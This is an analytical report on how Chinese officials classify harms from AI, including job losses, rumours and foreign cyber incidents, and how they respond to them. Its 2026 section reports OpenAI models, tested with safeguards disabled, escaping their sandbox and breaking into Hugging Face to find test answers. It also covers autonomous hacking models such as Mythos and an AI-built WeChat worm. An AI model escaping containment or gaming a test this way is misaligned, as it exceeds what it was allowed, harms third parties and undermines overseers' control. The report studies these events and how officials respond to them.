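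In November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised closer monitoring and early warning of job losses. Wang also wanted a social security system better suited to changing forms of work, with a basic safety net for everyone. 每日经济新闻's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that Wang made these remarks at a briefing on new sources of growth. The commission had planned a separate briefing on security. 第一财经's *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (2026) adds that the State Council's general office had recently told officials to reduce the effects of AI replacing workers and to use the technology to create jobs.

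The Next Web argues that the Party sees a surge in unemployment as a threat to social stability. That is probably right, and the 2024 permit freeze supports it. Still, officials have good reasons to describe job losses as a welfare issue before anyone protests. If they called job losses a security threat, they would be admitting that a technology they promote endangers society, and workers might conclude that their complaints had political weight.

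Emotional dependence on AI is less readily treated as a threat to stability. Wang discussed it under mental health, and called for clearer boundaries between people and machines, intervention against addiction and better access to psychological help. The CAC's first draft of rules for human-like companion services, published in December 2025, took a similar approach. It would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. The draft also included the usual ban on content that endangers national security. Under these rules, a companion that encouraged self-harm would be a welfare failure, while one that encouraged users to join a banned protest would probably fall under the security clause.

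### Testing five possible triggers

| Possible trigger | Cases in favour | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Tibetan posts; AI-made police officers | False war reports that drew warnings and administrative penalties |
| Potential for collective action | 2024 robotaxi permit freeze | Fake school and food scares |
| Speed of spread | Missing-child rumour in Shanghai, 2024 | OpenClaw; punishment of posts with small audiences |
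| Damage to critical systems | Response to the Wuhan outage | Technical language about the same outage |
| A foreign link | The MSS minister's later account of OpenClaw | ChatGPT rumour in Gansu; first OpenClaw warnings |

The best single piece of evidence is for the potential for collective action. Regulators froze permits in 2024 because of public feeling, with no accident to investigate. But one case can't establish a rule, and the account of the freeze relies on unnamed sources. The mild penalties for rumours about schools and food suggest that a topic likely to anger people isn't enough by itself to make officials treat a harm as a threat to stability. Officials may react to people who have already organised, or to a grievance that they can't dismiss as false. The police could announce that there was no norovirus outbreak, but officials couldn't deny the taxi drivers' fear of losing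 work in the same way.

Political content should matter most, since the doctrine and Chen Yixin's list of AI risks both put political security first. The published cases only partly support this. OECD's *Chinese Police Crack Down on AI-Generated Misinformation Online* (2026) describes false war reports from Gansu and Henan that led to warnings, deletions and administrative penalties. Although war is a sensitive subject, the police handled these posts much like false reports of floods. The Tibetan cases do suggest that political content matters, and the police, who control what they publish, have probably withheld others. Political content is still the most likely reason for a severe response, but these cases alone can't prove it.

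Speed affects how soon the police act and how many people they pursue. In the Shanghai case, a group linked to a technology company spread false stories about a missing four-year-old through more than 100 accounts, and the authorities arrested 12 people, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake News on Missing Child Incident Leads to Arrests* (2024). The scale made this a larger criminal case, but not a political one. In a much smaller case that did not involve AI, police in Hubei detained a man for three days over a false missing-child report that drew about 8,000 views.

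These cases offer little evidence of how China treats AI damage to critical systems. The Wuhan outage disrupted main roads and drew in central agencies within weeks, which suggests that larger disruptions draw a higher-level response, although the scale did not change how the outage was explained. None of the cases involved an AI system that shut down a power grid or a bank, where the emergency rules would bring in the police and central authorities much sooner.

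A tool's foreign origin alone matters less than one might expect. Hong used ChatGPT, but his false story was not treated as a foreign plot. OpenClaw was developed outside China, yet the first official warnings, in March, focused on bad settings and careless installation. Six months later Chen, the minister responsible for catching spies, put OpenClaw under espionage and leaks. The agent's weaknesses were much the same as in March, so the new framing probably reflected his role.

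## When is harm from a foreign AI model treated as a hostile act?

Chinese officials treat cyber harm as a hostile act when they attribute it to a foreign state, usually to an intelligence service. In two prominent cases in 2025, they blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA), and in one of them an investigator said the attackers had used AI. When the only foreign element was the product, officials questioned the manufacturer or told users to be careful.

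### What the law requires

Chinese law offers several ways to deal with cyber harm from abroad, and only the espionage route requires a link to spies. Under Article 4(4) of the Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, a cyber attack counts as espionage if it meets two conditions. It must target something like a state body, critical information infrastructure or an organisation that handles secrets. An "espionage organization" or its agents must also have carried it out, instigated it or paid for it, or someone else must have carried it out in collusion with them.

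That wording is from LexisNexis' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The law firm Pillsbury translates the part about collusion slightly differently but also requires the link. An AI agent that broke into a ministry because of a design fault would therefore not meet the test, no matter how many files it copied. The article ends with a catch-all for other espionage activity, which gives the MSS some discretion, but officials would still have to explain why a malfunction was espionage.

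Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law is much broader than its predecessor, Article 75. According to the Library of Congress, Article 75 applied to overseas attacks, intrusions and similar acts against critical information infrastructure, and only if the consequences were grave. Since January 2026, the article has covered any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. In CSET's translation of the current text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), "severe" consequences are now required only for sanctions. If they occur, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments may freeze the foreign organisation's or person's assets, or take "other necessary sanctions".

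Article 77 does not require a link to a state or proof of intent. Article 76 defines cybersecurity to include preventing accidents as well as attacks, so on the plain wording a careless foreign developer could be liable. Liability would not be automatic, because officials must pursue it "in accordance with law", which presumably means finding another provision that the developer broke.

Article 77 does not define "severe". The best guide is Article 61, which sets fines for network operators and gives a large data leak and a partial loss of function in critical infrastructure as examples. A freeze works only if the company has assets that Chinese authorities can reach. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially serves users in mainland China, so they may have few assets there to freeze.

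| Provision | What officials must find | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Espionage Law, Art. 4(4) | An attack on a protected target, linked to an espionage organisation | An espionage case |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 77 | Overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity | Legal liability; asset freezes or other sanctions if the results are severe |
| Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 29 and 66 | Hacking, or supplying tools specifically for it | If not a crime, up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 1 million yuan |
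| Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 24 and 62 | A provider installed malware, or failed to fix or report a defect | Fines of up to 10 million yuan in the worst cases |
| Cybersecurity Law, Arts. 37 and 67 | An infrastructure operator used a product that needed a security review and had not passed one | The operator must stop using it and pay one to ten times its price |
| Cybersecurity Law, Art. 59 | A cyber incident caused a sudden incident or a workplace accident | Officials apply the emergency and work safety laws |

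Some of these provisions are hard to apply to AI models. Article 29's ban on hacking tools covers programs "specifically used" for hacking, which hardly describes a general-purpose model that is also good at finding software flaws. Police would have an easier case against the person who told the model to hack. The duty to fix defects falls on providers of network products and services, but the law mainly governs networks inside mainland China. If a foreign company doesn't offer its model there, a Chinese reseller would be the more obvious target.

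The security review, by contrast, comes before any harm. Officials only have to decide that a purchase for critical infrastructure may affect national security, and the Chinese buyer faces the penalty for skipping the review. A regulator can therefore keep a foreign model out of the power grid without accusing anyone of an attack.

### Five explanations for one harm

Suppose an AI agent built on an American model gets into the scheduling system of a Chinese port and stops all loading for a day. Officials could explain the stoppage in at least five ways. No Chinese law lists these explanations, but each resembles something officials or official publications have said about AI and cyber harm.

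| Reading | What happened at the port | What would support it | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The agent misread a task | Logs showing the fault | Repairs and an inquiry |
| Developer's negligence | The company knew of the fault and left it | Earlier warnings or reports | Orders to correct it, fines |
| Misuse by criminals | A gang used the agent to demand a ransom | Suspects, messages, payments | A police case |
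| Unfair technological dominance | The port depended on technology that a foreign state could control | A foreign law, export rule or technical capability | Chinese substitutes, limits on purchases |
| Attack directed by a state | An intelligence service gave the agent its orders | A link to the service | A public accusation, wanted notices, sanctions |

An accident and negligence can look identical to the victim because they differ in what the developer knew beforehand. In September 2026, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) called the OpenAI model behind an intrusion that July "out of control" and did not accuse the American state of an attack. This is close to treating the intrusion as an accident, though it leaves open whether OpenAI had been careless.

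Treating the harm as a crime makes it easier to cooperate with foreign governments. Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy take this approach in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a report on the misuse of AI by terrorists and transnational criminal groups. It followed discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One chapter is about whether China and the United States can contain the danger together. The scholars don't speak for the government, but their report shows that people in Beijing can discuss harm from advanced AI as a shared problem.

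Unlike the other four readings, dominance doesn't explain who caused the stoppage. It is a complaint about the conditions that made the port vulnerable, and officials can add it to any of the others. Jiang reported that in September 2025 Chen Yixin accused certain countries of "exploiting their first-mover advantage to establish cyber hegemony" and of monopolising the rules. Chen wanted better mechanisms for countersanctions, which target governments and would not fix a faulty agent.

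### The Asian Winter Games

The best-documented case of attribution involving AI began at the Asian Winter Games, held in Harbin from 7 to 14 February 2025. On 3 April, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center reported 270,167 cyberattacks from abroad on the Games' information systems between 26 January and 14 February. It traced 170,864 of them (63.24 percent) to the United States and 40,449 to Singapore, according to Global Times' *External forces attack China's critical network infrastructure during 9th Asian Winter Games* (2025).

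The total is probably less alarming than it sounds. The centre's description of the traffic includes mass scanning of ports (the numbered entry points through which computers accept connections) as well as attempts to exploit flaws. Automated scanning is constant on the internet, and large international events attract plenty of it. The centre said the attacks had no serious effect on the games.

The Netherlands was the largest source of attacks on critical infrastructure in the surrounding province, Heilongjiang. The centre counted 37.98 million attacks from there and 11.79 million from the United States, but it still "highly suspected" a connection to the US government. It cited the attackers' techniques, timing, time zone, language and other behaviour, and pointed to earlier Chinese reports that American agencies used rented servers in the Netherlands and Germany as relays. The investigators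 thus accepted that an attack coming from one country may be directed by another.

Twelve days later, on 15 April, police in Harbin made far more specific accusations. They put Katheryn A. Wilson, Robert J. Snelling and Stephen W. Johnson on a wanted list and said the three worked for the NSA. *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks* (Cui, 2025) reports that investigators attributed the operation to the NSA's hacking unit, the Office of Tailored Access Operations. Police also alleged that the University of California and Virginia Tech were involved.

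According to the police, the NSA used front organisations to buy internet addresses in various countries and rented servers anonymously in Europe and Asia. It first targeted registration, travel and competition entry systems, which held a lot of personal data, and later tried to disrupt the games. It also allegedly attacked energy, transport, water, telecommunications and defence research bodies in the province, and sent encrypted data to certain Windows computers, apparently to activate existing back doors (hidden means of access). Police said the NSA's attacks peaked on 3 February, whereas the technical centre had found that foreign attacks in general peaked on 8 February. The two dates may describe different sets of traffic.

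The detailed claim about AI came from Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360 Security Technology, a Chinese cybersecurity company that took part in the investigation. Zhou said AI had clearly generated some of the code, and that the attackers had used AI to plan their tools, look for vulnerabilities and monitor traffic. He also said they had used large models and agents to create many "digital hackers", which could choose methods and launch attacks far faster than people.

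Zhou's first claim is plausible, since programmers were widely using AI to write code by early 2025. His claim about digital hackers is a much bigger one for that date. In the remarks Cui quotes, Zhou does not name a model or explain how the investigators recognised its work. His company also sells protection against such attacks. Global Times' account of the earlier technical report does not mention AI.

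The use of AI made the attack seem more dangerous, but it wasn't the reason the attack was treated as hostile. Police blamed the NSA and three people they said worked for it, and nobody accused the developer of whatever model the attackers had used.

Bodeen (2025) notes in *China says it’s pursuing 3 alleged U.S. operatives for carrying out cyberattacks* that the police did not explain how they had obtained the names. Bodeen adds that the United States had also long named Chinese hackers, and that the Justice Department had announced action against 12 Chinese nationals the month before. The accusation also came as the two countries were entering a trade war, according to DW's *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games* (2025). China said it had raised the matter with Washington (Chen, Master and Lee, *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA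 agents*).

### The National Time Service Center

The MSS made a similar accusation on 19 October 2025, this time with no reported role for AI. It said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates China's standard time and supplies precise timing to banks, power companies, telecommunications networks and the armed forces.

*Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025) gives the ministry's timeline. On 25 March 2022, the NSA began using a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to control several employees' phones and steal information from them. From April 2023, it used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024, it deployed 42 specialised tools against internal networks and tried to get into a high-precision timing system.

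As evidence of who was responsible, the ministry said the attacks were launched late at night or early in the morning, Beijing time, through rented servers in the United States, Europe and Asia. It also said the attackers used forged digital certificates and strong encryption to hide their traces. Night in Beijing is daytime in America, but many criminals also attack at night, when staff are asleep, so the timing alone doesn't show that the attackers were American.

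The ministry called its evidence "irrefutable", according to AFP's *China says US waged cyberattacks on national time centre* (2025). Its post did not include that evidence or name the phone brand, as Associated Press' *China says the U.S. used dozens of ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) notes. The US embassy replied with a complaint about Chinese hacking and did not address the allegation.

In its post, the ministry said an attack on the centre could have caused power cuts and transport failures, but the damage it reported was theft and intrusion. The games had also escaped serious disruption, so the target and the suspected attacker seem to matter more to a finding of hostility than the actual harm. The emergency rules, by contrast, put damage first.

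### Nvidia's chips

The CAC took a softer line with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. It summoned the company on 31 July 2025 to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

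The CAC's argument was about what the United States might be able to do. Unnamed American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and switching them off remotely was mature, and American lawmakers wanted such tracking in exported chips. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) identifies a bill, the Chip Security Act, which would have required mechanisms to detect smuggling but had not advanced since it was introduced in May 2025. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. The CAC did not report that anyone had switched off a Chinese data centre or call Nvidia an arm of American intelligence.

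Officials acted on the suspicion anyway, and within weeks they had sent notices discouraging firms from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the CAC told companies including Alibaba to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

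China had loosened the policy by August 2026, when it let in limited deliveries of a more powerful Nvidia chip for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, and that Chinese-made chips had meanwhile taken over the domestic market. Officials would probably not have admitted any Nvidia chips if they had been sure that the company's products were American weapons. Worry about dependence and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers explain the pattern better than the discovery of an attack does.

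### The warning about relay services

On 8 June 2026 the MSS published a warning about access to foreign AI models through "AI relay stations" (AI中转站), services that sit between users and model developers. A relay combines many companies' models behind one connection, so a customer can switch between Chinese and foreign systems without opening separate accounts. The warning did not blame a foreign state. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interpreted it as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from AI developers to these intermediaries.

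Relays are popular partly because they get around restrictions. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, describes a grey market in which Chinese developers use them to reach Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which they value for coding. The ministry openly acknowledged the attraction. In the text carried by 新华网, it credited relays with convenience, low prices and filling a gap in the market, before describing four dangers:

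- Some operators keep users' data without proper encryption, or sell it to other AI companies for training.
- Some pass off a weak model as an expensive one, so that customers rely on poor answers.
- Some services contain back doors that criminals can use to steal passwords or take control of a device.
- Some send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose personal information, trade secrets or even state secrets.

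The ministry blamed dishonest or careless middlemen, and "lawbreakers" (不法分子) in the case of the back doors. It did not accuse American AI companies of anything. Most of its advice resembled consumer protection guidance. It advised people to choose an authorised service, remove sensitive details before uploading a document, change access keys regularly, and stop if an unexpected charge appeared. Only the last item concerned national security, asking people to call the ministry's hotline if they suspected someone of using a relay to steal state secrets.

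The ministry's advice to use official or properly authorised connections has a political effect. Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially support users in mainland China, so someone who followed the advice strictly would mostly end up with Chinese models.

Officials have handled other foreign data transfers in a similar way. In May 2025, customers of a foreign fashion brand received text messages warning that their personal information might have leaked. Investigators found that the brand's Chinese business had been sending huge amounts of customer data to its headquarters abroad. The CAC's magazine presented this as a problem of personal data protection and did not mention spying.

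### How a case moves from one reading to another

Technical evidence can settle some of these questions. In the port example, logs might show that the agent had misread its instructions, which would support the view that the stoppage was an accident. Old emails might show that the developer had known about the fault for months, and a ransom demand would suggest that a criminal gang was responsible. Investigators would have to connect a person, a tool or a payment to an intelligence service before calling the stoppage a state attack, and governments rarely publish how they make that connection.

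AI makes it harder to identify who is behind an incident. In 2025, Chinese investigators cited clues that reflect human habits, including working hours, time zones and language. An AI agent can work at any hour and write in any language. Its instructions and activity records would be better evidence of who sent it, if anyone did, but the foreign developer may hold them. Investigators would then have to decide whether to believe the developer's account of what went wrong.

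Politics affects when officials accuse someone. The MSS announced the attack on the time centre 16 months after the last incident in its timeline, and the Harbin police named the three people they accused during a trade dispute. The accusations could still be true, since investigations take time and intelligence agencies have good reasons to protect their sources. Officials can also choose how much detail to give. When the CAC's magazine retold the story of the games in September 2026, it called the attacks part of an "invisible cyber war" but described them only as coming from abroad.

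An AI model's nationality is weak evidence that a foreign state intended the harm. The developer may be American while the user is in another country and the server in a third, and the developer may know nothing about the attack. For example, the Hunan undergraduates' search for software flaws with Claude was not an American operation just because Claude is an American model.

A developer's nationality can still be relevant to risk, as the Nvidia case shows. A government can pass laws that bind its own companies, so Chinese officials have some reason to ask whether Washington could order an American developer to cut off a service or hand over data. That risk is a reason to keep a foreign model away from a port's control systems. If the port did stop, officials would still need evidence of an order to show that the American government was responsible.

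## How did Beijing react to the foreign AI incidents of 2026?

In their main public statements on four prominent foreign AI cases in 2026, Chinese officials did not accuse anyone of a hostile act. Their sharpest warning was about Claude Mythos, an American model that had done no known harm in China. They said less about an OpenAI test that ended in a real break-in, and hardly anything about a worm that could have hijacked WeChat accounts.

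Only one of the four cases fully fits the definition of an AI incident. At Hugging Face, an American company, AI agents broke into computer systems without being told to. Mythos and OpenAI's Astra were models whose abilities worried people, and the WeChat worm was a demonstration by researchers who had warned the app's owner first.

### Claude Mythos, from April

Anthropic announced in April that it had built Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software flaws by itself, and that it would not release the model to the public because people might misuse it. Through an alliance called Project Glasswing, it gave more than 40 organisations a preview version so they could strengthen their defences. Chinese companies could not expect to be invited. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies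 from its services the year before, citing American national security.

Li Yan, an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank with ties to the MSS, objected mainly to this exclusion. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) acknowledged that such models could penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and defence networks. Those with access included the American and British governments, Amazon, Apple and Google. Li called this group "an exclusive AI club" and saw the restricted access as an attempt to preserve American leadership through monopoly. If China were cut off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards, Li wrote, its national security would face "grave threats".

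Li's argument was about technological dominance and did not depend on anyone attacking China. Li's remedy was "independent and controllable" technology, a phrase that also appears in the National Security Law. Li also saw an opportunity for China to show that it governed AI better than the United States, where a few companies decided how to develop and use the technology.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 Security Technology, who had said the NSA used AI against the Asian Winter Games, was more alarmed about the Mythos model itself. He told a cybersecurity conference in Beijing that it was a "cyber nuclear weapon" and that China needed its own equivalent. According to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*, Zhou said Mythos had made finding vulnerabilities a hundred times faster and much cheaper, and had "democratised" cyberattacks.

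The nuclear comparison is loose, because few countries can build nuclear weapons, whereas Zhou feared that attacks would become cheap and common. But it explains why he wanted China to match the American capability. He praised the Americans as "astute" for creating Glasswing, the arrangement that Li condemned as a closed club. Zhou also has a commercial interest, since a national effort to build a Chinese Mythos would probably bring work to companies like his.

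Neither Li nor Zhou speaks for the government. In early August, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that officials privately feared someone could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon. In public, they were promoting China as a supplier of cheap, open AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, expressed the fear openly on 13 September, when he named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in his article on AI risks. According to Martin, he described a new phase of "AI versus AI" in cybersecurity and presented China as a country that would help poorer nations close the "intelligence gap".

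Li, Zhou and Chen agreed that Mythos was a national security problem, but they demanded different things from Anthropic. Li's complaint implied that the company should share its technology more widely. Zhou's implied that it was dangerous for anyone to have the technology unless China did too. Chen wanted stronger Chinese defences and criticised export controls and closed-source products in general. None of them accused Anthropic of attacking China.

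### The Hugging Face intrusion, July

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and login credentials. The company had found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models on its site, and it did not yet know whose agents they were.

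OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

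China had some reason to worry about this, because Chinese laboratories publish their open models on Hugging Face, and an intruder who tampered with the files there could have harmed developers in many countries, including China. But the public response was slow. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian presented a new Chinese position paper on governing cyberspace, which called for international rules to deal with the "disruptive impact" of AI on cyber security. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026*, does not mention Hugging Face, although presenting the paper gave Lin an obvious chance to bring it up. The ministry may have commented on other days.

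On 1 September Wang Lihong, a CAC official, included recent escapes from test environments in her list of AI risks. Two weeks later the CAC's magazine published an account of the intrusion. In the magazine's version, Hugging Face urgently asked American closed-source models for help, but their "rigid" safety mechanisms blocked its requests, and it eventually relied on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to "resolve the crisis" (化解危机). The writers added that OpenAI later admitted that its own GPT-5.6 Sol, which was out of control, was responsible.

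The two American companies' accounts support only part of this.

| Claim in the magazine | The companies' accounts |
|---|---|
| American closed models refused to help | Broadly true: safety filters on commercial models blocked the requests |
| GLM-5.2 resolved the crisis | Overstated: GLM-5.2 helped to analyse the intrusion, while the victim's own security staff and systems detected and stopped it |
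| The culprit was GPT-5.6 Sol | Misleading: several models took part, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage |
| The model was out of control | Fair: nobody had told the models to attack another company |

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events that the intruder left. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face then closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials, but it did not credit GLM-5.2 with those repairs.

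The company also drew a narrower lesson than the magazine. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run themselves, but said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The magazine's complaint about rigid safeguards is in tension with China's own guidance. TC260, the standards committee, counts a model's sharing of hacking techniques as a security incident, so a Chinese company that followed its guide carefully might also block requests full of attack code.

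The mistake about GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain as propaganda, because China gained no obvious advantage from naming one OpenAI model when the company had blamed another. OpenAI had mentioned an unreleased model in its first announcement and identified it as the main cause nearly three weeks before the magazine's article appeared. The writers probably used the one model name readers would recognise, or relied on early news reports.

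Their choice of words is more relevant to whether they treated the intrusion as hostile. The word translated here as "culprit", 肇事者, commonly refers to someone who causes an accident, such as a driver in a car crash. Together with "out of control", it makes the intrusion sound like a dangerous accident at an American company. The writers did not mention that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, which would have been a good argument that the company was negligent.

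### The Astra slowdown, August

In its next announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. The announcement involved no new break-in, and OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

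The slowdown was real but limited. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

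The CAC's magazine covered all this in one sentence, which said that Astra "may" have triggered the threshold in August and that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and development as a result. That was accurate for early August but two weeks out of date when the article appeared. The article then said that the Hugging Face and Astra events reflected security challenges that AI development had to face. It did not criticise OpenAI for building such a model or suggest that the American government might use it.

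Beijing responded very differently to a proposal that other companies slow down too. In the essay he published the day before Chen's article, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and continued limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted Washington to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

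Officials had no need to object to OpenAI's pause, since it did China no harm and might have helped Chinese competitors catch up. Amodei's plan, however, combined caution with measures that would hold China back. The same magazine could therefore cite a slowdown as evidence that AI was dangerous while the Foreign Ministry condemned a call for one. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Chinese AI experts rejected such appeals from the two companies and wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures and international cooperation. Although the headline refers to leaders, these were experts, so their views are only indirect evidence of the government's.

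### WeWorm, September

The fourth case was the closest to everyday life in China. On 8 September Calif, a cybersecurity company in California, showed that it could take over WeChat accounts with a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one device to another. The worm spread through WeChat calls, and the victim did not have to answer. Calif says in *WeWorm* (2026) that its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote a first working attack in about two days, then took another week to build the worm.

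WeChat and its Chinese version, Weixin, had about 1.44 billion monthly users at the end of June, and people use the app for payments as well as messages. An attacker needed to be in a victim's contacts, but each hijacked account gave access to more contacts. Calif thought criminals could have compromised more than a billion phones or accounts.

Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, about the flaw on 24 July. Cooperation began badly, because Calif's WeChat accounts then stopped working for several days. Tencent issued updates on 21 August, and a week later Calif confirmed that its attack no longer worked on anyone. Calif published the demonstration 11 days later but withheld the technical details. Tencent found no evidence that anyone had misused the flaw or compromised any accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026).

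AFP asked China's Foreign Ministry about the worm the next day. The spokesperson Mao Ning answered, "I'm not familiar with the specifics," according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*. She added only that China wanted to promote AI for good and prevent its "abuse and malicious use". She did not mention Calif, Tencent or the United States.

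AFP's next question was about an American agency's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories had stolen capabilities from American models. Mao called on the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China". This was a stronger objection than Mao had made earlier in the briefing to an American company's ability to hijack Chinese accounts.

Her first answer is weak evidence of what the government thought. Spokespeople often say they are unfamiliar with a case when they have no agreed position, and the MSS or the police could have been investigating secretly. The answer does show that the ministry saw no need to have a protest ready, although Tencent had known about the flaw for more than six weeks.

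Commentators in China had more to say. A technology writer on the news portal 凤凰网 described WeWorm as a security experiment that people had stopped in time, not a large attack on WeChat users. The writer especially valued that an American company had found the flaw and a Chinese one had fixed it, and argued that such channels for reporting flaws mattered most when governments distrusted each other. Calif had also called for the two countries to work together. *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool* (Capelouto, 2026) also cited experts who thought safety could be a good starting point for talks between China and the United States.

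### What the doctrine predicted

Under a strict reading of the comprehensive national security concept, all four cases would be national security matters, whether or not an enemy was behind them. The doctrine gives officials reasons to warn the public, protect important networks and reduce dependence on foreign technology, without requiring them to blame a foreign government.

| Case | What a strict reading predicts | What officials or official media said |
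|---|---|---|
| Mythos | A danger to critical infrastructure and a reason for self-reliance | Much the same, from the minister of state security |
| Hugging Face | A warning that escaped agents could reach Chinese networks | A dangerous accident abroad, and a success for a Chinese model |
| Astra | Alarm that a foreign company had an even stronger hacking tool | A neutral report of OpenAI's slowdown |
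| WeWorm | A threat to public order, personal data and political security | Unfamiliarity with the case and a general wish to prevent misuse |

The prediction fits Mythos best. Chen connected the model to critical infrastructure, as the doctrine would suggest. But he did so five months after Anthropic's announcement, a long time if he thought the danger was urgent.

An article in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened by saying that AI was reshaping the boundaries of national security, and used the Hugging Face and Astra incidents to illustrate the point. It treated an American accident as a national security lesson without claiming that an enemy had caused it. But its conclusion was a general one about balancing security with development. It did not tell Chinese companies to check whether their own test environments had the same weaknesses, which would have been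 a more practical warning.

By 1 September OpenAI had publicly placed Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, but Chen's article 12 days later named only Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. He may have finished most of it before OpenAI's announcement, or he may have chosen models already in use outside the companies because an unreleased model was a less immediate threat.

WeWorm fits the prediction worst. Anyone who controlled many WeChat accounts could have spread political rumours through messages that seemed to come from friends, which is close to the first danger on Chen's list. Officials also had legal arguments in the Cybersecurity Law's articles on overseas activity and hacking tools. They could have called the demonstration reckless, or asked why an American company had built a complete worm when a simpler test would have proved that the flaw existed, but the Foreign Ministry did neither.

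### Why the response was so restrained

The absence of a foreign government from these events explains much of Beijing's reaction. The best evidence is a statement from 3 March, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos. Shenzhen TV asked about reports that the US Department of War was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and other networks. Although the reports described negotiations rather than an attack, spokesperson Mao called the United States "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" and promised to protect China with "all measures necessary" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

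Six months later, the same spokesperson said almost nothing about an American worm that already worked. The American military had reportedly planned to look for weaknesses it could exploit in a conflict, whereas Calif had told Tencent how to fix one. Because the cases differ in both state involvement and hostile intent, comparing them can't establish how much each factor affected the reaction. They do show that officials can react sharply to an AI threat before it has harmed anyone. The reaction may also depend on who asks the question. Chinese state broadcasters often ask about subjects the ministry wants to discuss, while AFP's question about WeWorm was probably less welcome.

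Mythos falls between these two cases. Anthropic is a private company, but it had given the American government access to the model, and Chen attributed the new hacking capability to "some countries" as well as organisations. That may be why he treated Mythos more seriously than the CAC's magazine treated Astra.

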